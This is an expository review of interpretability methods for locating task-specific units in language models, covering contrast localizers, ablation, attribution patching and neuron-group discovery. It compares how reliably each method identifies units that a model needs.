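A contrast localizer is a method from brain imaging. Researchers scan people during two tasks that differ mainly in one mental process, then look for regions that are more active during one than the other. To find regions involved in language, for example, they compare reading sentences with reading lists of made-up words.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast to look for a "language network" in language models. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, later followed their procedure:

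1. Run the model on both sets of texts and record every unit's activation at the last token of each text.
2. Ignore whether the activation is positive or negative, and keep only its size.
3. For each unit, compare the two sets with Welch's t statistic, t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where μ is the mean size, s² the variance and n the number of texts.
4. Select the units with the highest t, such as the top 1%.

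The units here are entries in the hidden state after each layer, not feed-forward units. Each entry sums contributions from many earlier parts of the model, so removing it can disturb several functions at once.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that setting the selected units to zero harmed the model's language more than zeroing the same number of other units. The selected units' activations also predicted recordings of people's brain activity better than random units' activations did.

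*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) argues that outlier units could explain the ablation result. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing those values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer selected a few of these units, zeroing them would harm the model's language performance even if they had no special role in language. A random control would probably not reveal the problem. If a model had ten such units, a random 1% of all its units would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

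The objection is stronger against the ablation than against the ranking. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged, because its numerator and denominator grow equally. An outlier therefore ranks highly only if it responds consistently more to sentences than to made-up words. Some outliers may do so, and zeroing even a few could cause most of the damage. Mean ablation would be a better test, since it sets each unit to its average activation instead of zero.

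### Theory of mind and mathematics

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the method to two kinds of reasoning. They tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, ranging from 3 billion to 90 billion parameters.

To find units for theory of mind, or reasoning about what others believe, the researchers compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story describe something that no longer matches reality, but only the first requires thinking about someone's mind. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They then zeroed the top-ranked 1% of units and gave the models multiple-choice tests. As controls, they zeroed the lowest-ranked 1% and 15 random sets.

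Removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the lowest-ranked units lowered accuracy significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. The mathematics units also failed a check for specificity, because removing them lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

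These results count against the localizer as a way of finding units that a model needs for reasoning, but it may have failed because the contrasts were too small and narrow. Twenty stories may be too few to separate real differences from chance, and the ranking would have a top 1% even if every difference were due to chance. The sums involved only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes algebra and geometry.

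The lowest-ranked units may also have been a poor control. If Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by the same t statistic, the lowest-ranked would be those that responded more to easy sums than to hard ones, and a model could well need them for mathematics. Units that respond to hard sums might also help with demanding problems in general, including complicated stories. Jamaa and colleagues based the contrast between hard and easy sums on a brain network that responds to many kinds of difficult task.

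### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The localizer worked better for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used BLiMP, a test with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

For each phenomenon, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 500 pairs to select the top 1% of units, then zeroed those units and tested the model on the other 500. Across seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed random units.

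The loss of accuracy varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.72 in Mistral-7B, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54 points. If the threshold for necessity is a five-point loss, the selected units are necessary in four of the seven models.

Two further results make outliers an unlikely explanation. First, when Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the localizer separately on each half of the pairs for a phenomenon, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same. When they repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, with half randomly labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%. If the ranking favoured outliers whatever the contrast, the same units should have appeared in both halves here too. Second, mean-ablating the selected units did more damage than mean-ablating random ones.

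The contrast in this study was much closer to the skill under test. The researchers chose units by comparing grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then tested whether the model could tell such sentences apart. They also used 500 pairs instead of ten stories of each kind. Comparing probabilities may also have helped, because a small shift can change which sentence is more probable. The same shift might not change the written answers that Jamaa and colleagues scored.

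However, phenomena whose units responded more reliably, as shown by a high overlap between the two halves, did not show significantly larger drops in accuracy. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a grammatical error while contributing little to the model's judgement.

### Units in a Sudoku model

An activation ranking can identify units with a large, very specific effect, at least in a small model trained on one task. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer only on the steps of solved Sudoku puzzles. The model correctly completed 97.5% of new grids.

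Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for units that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, which Sudoku players call a naked single. They scored each unit in the last feed-forward layer by an activation gap:

gap = mean activation with one possible digit − highest mean activation with any other number of possible digits.

Most gaps were close to zero, but 91 units had gaps above 3.0. These units covered the whole grid, with one unit for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

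The researchers tested these units on 1,000 new positions that contained two naked singles. They mean-ablated the unit or units for the cell that the model was about to fill. The probability of the correct move fell by 0.59, while the score for filling the other cell rose slightly. The other cell was a good control because general damage to the model should have affected both cells.

The units are necessary for choosing that cell next, but this doesn't mean the model needs them to work out the digit. Before the last feed-forward layer, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine options for its cell in 98.77% of cases. The units then raise the scores of all nine digits for the cell by nearly the same amount. After the ablation, the model would often fill the other naked single instead, which is also a correct move, so the number of puzzles it solves might change very little.

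### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates each unit's effect all at once, so ranking the units takes far less computation than it would by removing them one at a time. The method uses two versions of a problem with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each unit, it estimates how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 on the first problem would change if that unit had the activation it has on the second.

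The estimate for unit i is

effect ≈ (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂m/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the unit's activation on the first problem, a′ᵢ is its activation on the second, and m is the score for 101 minus the score for 102. The gradient ∂m/∂aᵢ measures how quickly m changes as the activation changes. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 on the first problem and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6, so swapping the activation should reduce the lead of 101 by 0.6.

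For each pair of problems, the method scores every unit by running the model once on each version and once backwards to calculate the gradients.

The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with a unit's activation, which can be badly wrong. Suppose m rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the activation is 3 on the first problem and 0 on the second, replacing the 3 with the 0 lowers m by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. The method can also miss redundant units, because a small change in one has no effect while the other is working.

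Hanna and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the gradient at several points between the two problems. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. The estimated effect is then −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

### Language and reasoning units

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching on six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of feed-forward units with the largest estimated effects.

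They then replaced those units' activations while the model did each of the other tasks. If the domains depend on different units, replacing the activations of the units for one language task should harm other language tasks but leave reasoning mostly intact. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the six models.

| Domain of the selected units | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
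|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much stronger evidence of specificity than Jamaa and colleagues found, although it varies between domains. At a threshold of 10%, the social units would not count as necessary for other social tasks.

Han and colleagues report an average loss of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% between them. The first figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain task pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers it to about 19%. Some formal tasks are also closely related, such as addition written in symbols and addition written in words, so part of the within-domain loss may come from testing nearly the same skill twice.

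The replacement activations came from the alternative version of each problem, which has a different answer. This can exaggerate the loss within a domain, because it adds evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. It can also understate the loss between domains, because a unit with the same activation on both versions is left unchanged. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results, so neither problem seems to explain the findings.

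Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the selected units might respond to words about people or objects without doing any reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the selection on GPT-2, which can process such words but answered the reasoning problems no better than chance. Its units separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation. But GPT-2 is much older and smaller than the other models, so it may also represent word meanings less well.

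Hanna and colleagues found less overlap among language tasks when they studied connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. In five smaller models, they selected the connections that mattered for each of ten tasks. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks as the number of shared connections divided by the number selected for either task. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of tasks about linguistic form, such as grammar, and 0.11 for pairs that combined one of these tasks with a task such as recalling a capital city.

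Even so, the connections selected for one grammar task were better at other tasks about linguistic form than at reasoning or recall. Two sets can therefore support similar skills even if they share few connections. The studies counted different things in models of different sizes, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

### Groups of units found without choosing a skill

Han and colleagues started with tasks that people had defined. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for feed-forward units that often matter for the same predictions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each unit by

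score = |h × ∂log p/∂h|,

where h is the unit's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the top five units in each layer for each prompt, then searched for groups of units that appeared together more often than chance would predict.

They tested the groups on new prompts by measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. A group had to meet three conditions within a set of layers:

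- Removing the group changes the prediction (KL of at least 0.7).
- Removing every other feed-forward unit in those layers has little effect (KL of at most 0.2).
- Removing the group along with all those other units changes the prediction (KL of at least 0.7).

In the second and third tests, the researchers always kept a few units that are important for many kinds of prompt. The third test checks that these units can't make the prediction without the group. The same baseline mattered a lot in the fruit fly simulations, where the protected neurons could produce nearly all of the response.

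One group of six units makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the group gave a median KL of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while removing six random units changed very little. Keeping the group and four protected units but removing the rest of the 86,016 units in their six layers gave a median KL of only 0.053.

The six units are necessary as a group, but no single one is. When only these six and the protected units were working, removing any one of the six left the average KL between 0.06 and 0.07. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the average KL from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy varies greatly between groups in the same model.

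Some groups support skills closer to those in Zhao and colleagues' study. Removing a group of 42 units changed the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from the right answer, 47, to 43. But retrieval and computation accounted for only 3.7% of the groups the researchers classified, while common phrases, such as "each other", accounted for 42.3%.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group met all three conditions in at least one layer. The tests measure whether the prediction changes, so a group can meet the conditions even if it pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

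### Testing units on the evidence that selected them

Choosing units for their effect and then reporting that effect on the same problems is circular. Suppose removing any one of 1,000 units has no real effect on accuracy, but random variation makes each measured effect differ from zero by about one percentage point. The largest measured loss would be about 3.2 points, but removing that unit would not change accuracy on new problems, on average.

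Selectivity can shrink in the same way. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for units that respond to a particular concept, such as Paris, in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They measured selectivity as the difference between a unit's average responses to that concept and to others, divided by the responses' standard deviation. For the most selective units in one model, selectivity fell from about 6 on the data used to choose them to about 2 on new data.

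Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new sentence pairs, and Shilov and colleagues by testing on new prompts. But new examples are only a partial safeguard if they share a template with the old ones. BLiMP's sentences are computer-generated, so a unit could respond to a regularity in both halves of the data. This is less of a concern because Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the selected units overlapped significantly with those selected using other grammar tests.

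Han and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they tested each set of units only on tasks that had not been used to select it. A quirk in one task's wording therefore could not by itself cause a drop in performance on another. Kniazev and Fijalkow chose units by their activation and then tested the units' effect on the model's moves, so the selection did not guarantee a large effect.

Testing on new data doesn't remove every advantage the selected units have, because the score and the test may measure nearly the same thing. When a unit's activation h is set to zero, the predicted change in log p is −h × ∂log p/∂h. Apart from the sign, this is Shilov and colleagues' score. Their method therefore selected units whose zero ablation was likely to change log p, then tested them with zero ablation. The result is still evidence about which units the model needs under that intervention, but selecting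 and testing units with mean ablation might identify a different set.

### Why the two rankings disagree

An activation ranking uses only how much a unit's activation changes, whereas an effect ranking also considers how much that change affects the rest of the model. Suppose one unit's activation changes by 5 between two problems and its gradient is 0.01, while another's changes by 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The first unit ranks higher by activation, but its estimated effect is 0.05, a tenth of the second unit's 0.5.

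Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on units for Chinese and English in 17 models. They zeroed the units for one language and measured how much the loss rose on new sentences in each language. With units chosen by estimated effect, removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

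The difference between the languages disappeared when Wu and colleagues ranked units by how much more active they were for one language. Among the nine models they tested this way, Chinese units had a significantly greater effect on Chinese in seven, and English units had a significantly greater effect on English in seven. Wu and colleagues explain that a unit can be very active for a language without much influencing the model's predictions. A researcher who used only one ranking might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which language depends on specialised units.

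Shilov and colleagues made a broader comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. They built groups of units using different scores and counted the new prompts on which at least one group passed all the tests. As a control, they shuffled units between groups within each layer.

| Score used to choose units | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Size of activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
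| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Activation alone did no better than the shuffled groups. This comparison favours the combined score because it estimates the effect of zeroing a unit. The comparison is also a harsh test of activation rankings, because it used the size of a unit's response to one prompt rather than a contrast between two conditions. The result therefore doesn't show that contrast localizers would fail as badly.

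Different activation rankings can also select different kinds of unit. When Wu and colleagues looked for units that respond to numbers, ranking by linear correlation selected only units whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number increased. A score that allowed for curved relationships also selected units that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range.

### The limits of choosing by effect

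Units with the largest effects may be necessary for almost everything a model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that disturbing a very small set of units made a model with 72 billion parameters collapse completely, with perplexity rising by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Han and colleagues' comparisons between domains matter because ranking units by their effect on one task does not guarantee that they affect only that task.

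How specific the effect is also depends on which components researchers remove. Li and Subramani found that sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were much less specific to a task than sets of individual feed-forward units. With the better of two selection methods, removing the heads and blocks selected for a task did only 5.4 percentage points more damage than removing those selected for other tasks. For individual units, the difference was 29.4 points with one method and 26.8 with the other.

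Whole blocks were less specific partly because the sets selected for different tasks overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. A block contains thousands of units, so two tasks can depend on different units in the same block.

However, the two methods often selected different units for the same task. Both multiplied the change in a unit's activation by an estimate of the unit's influence, but only one used the gradient as that estimate. Their selections overlapped by an average of only 0.16, by the same measure that Hanna and colleagues used. Either set could still be necessary, since a skill might depend on many more units than one method selects. But finding one set would not justify calling it the model's complete set of units for that task.

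In one of the six tasks, the model had to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Removing the units selected for this task left its accuracy unchanged. The units were therefore not necessary for the task, which shows that estimating an effect cannot replace testing it by ablation.

### Restoring a skill by transplanting activity

Transplanting activity can improve a model's performance even if ablation does not show where the skill depends on that activity. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied skills stored as soft prompts, which are learned vectors like those Wang and colleagues used to find skill neurons. For example, one skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, and another swapped neighbouring digits.

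The models could use either skill alone but usually failed when both soft prompts were present. Average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with at least 88.2% when the model applied the skills in two separate runs. To look for the cause, the researchers copied internal activity from a successful run into a failed one. This raised accuracy by at least ten percentage points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, it also worked better than copying activity from a run with the wrong skill, so the benefit usually depended on using the right skill.

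In another experiment, the researchers selected places in the model that seemed to be readouts of a skill and replaced the activity there with its mean. None of the 32 cases changed. The first experiment may suggest that the right activity is sufficient to restore a skill, and the second that its readout is unnecessary. Because the experiments involved different sets of cases, they don't establish both claims about the same activity. The researchers may also have selected the wrong readouts, or the model may have had other routes to the same answer.

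A successful transplant can also bypass the original fault. If the first skill's result never reaches the second, supplying that result at a later layer could produce the right answer without repairing its normal route. *When Skills Fail to Compose* therefore treats the improvements as evidence of what the intervention can do, not of how the failure arose. The study concerns whole patterns of activity rather than individual units, but the same problem would arise if researchers restored a skill by activating a few skill neurons.
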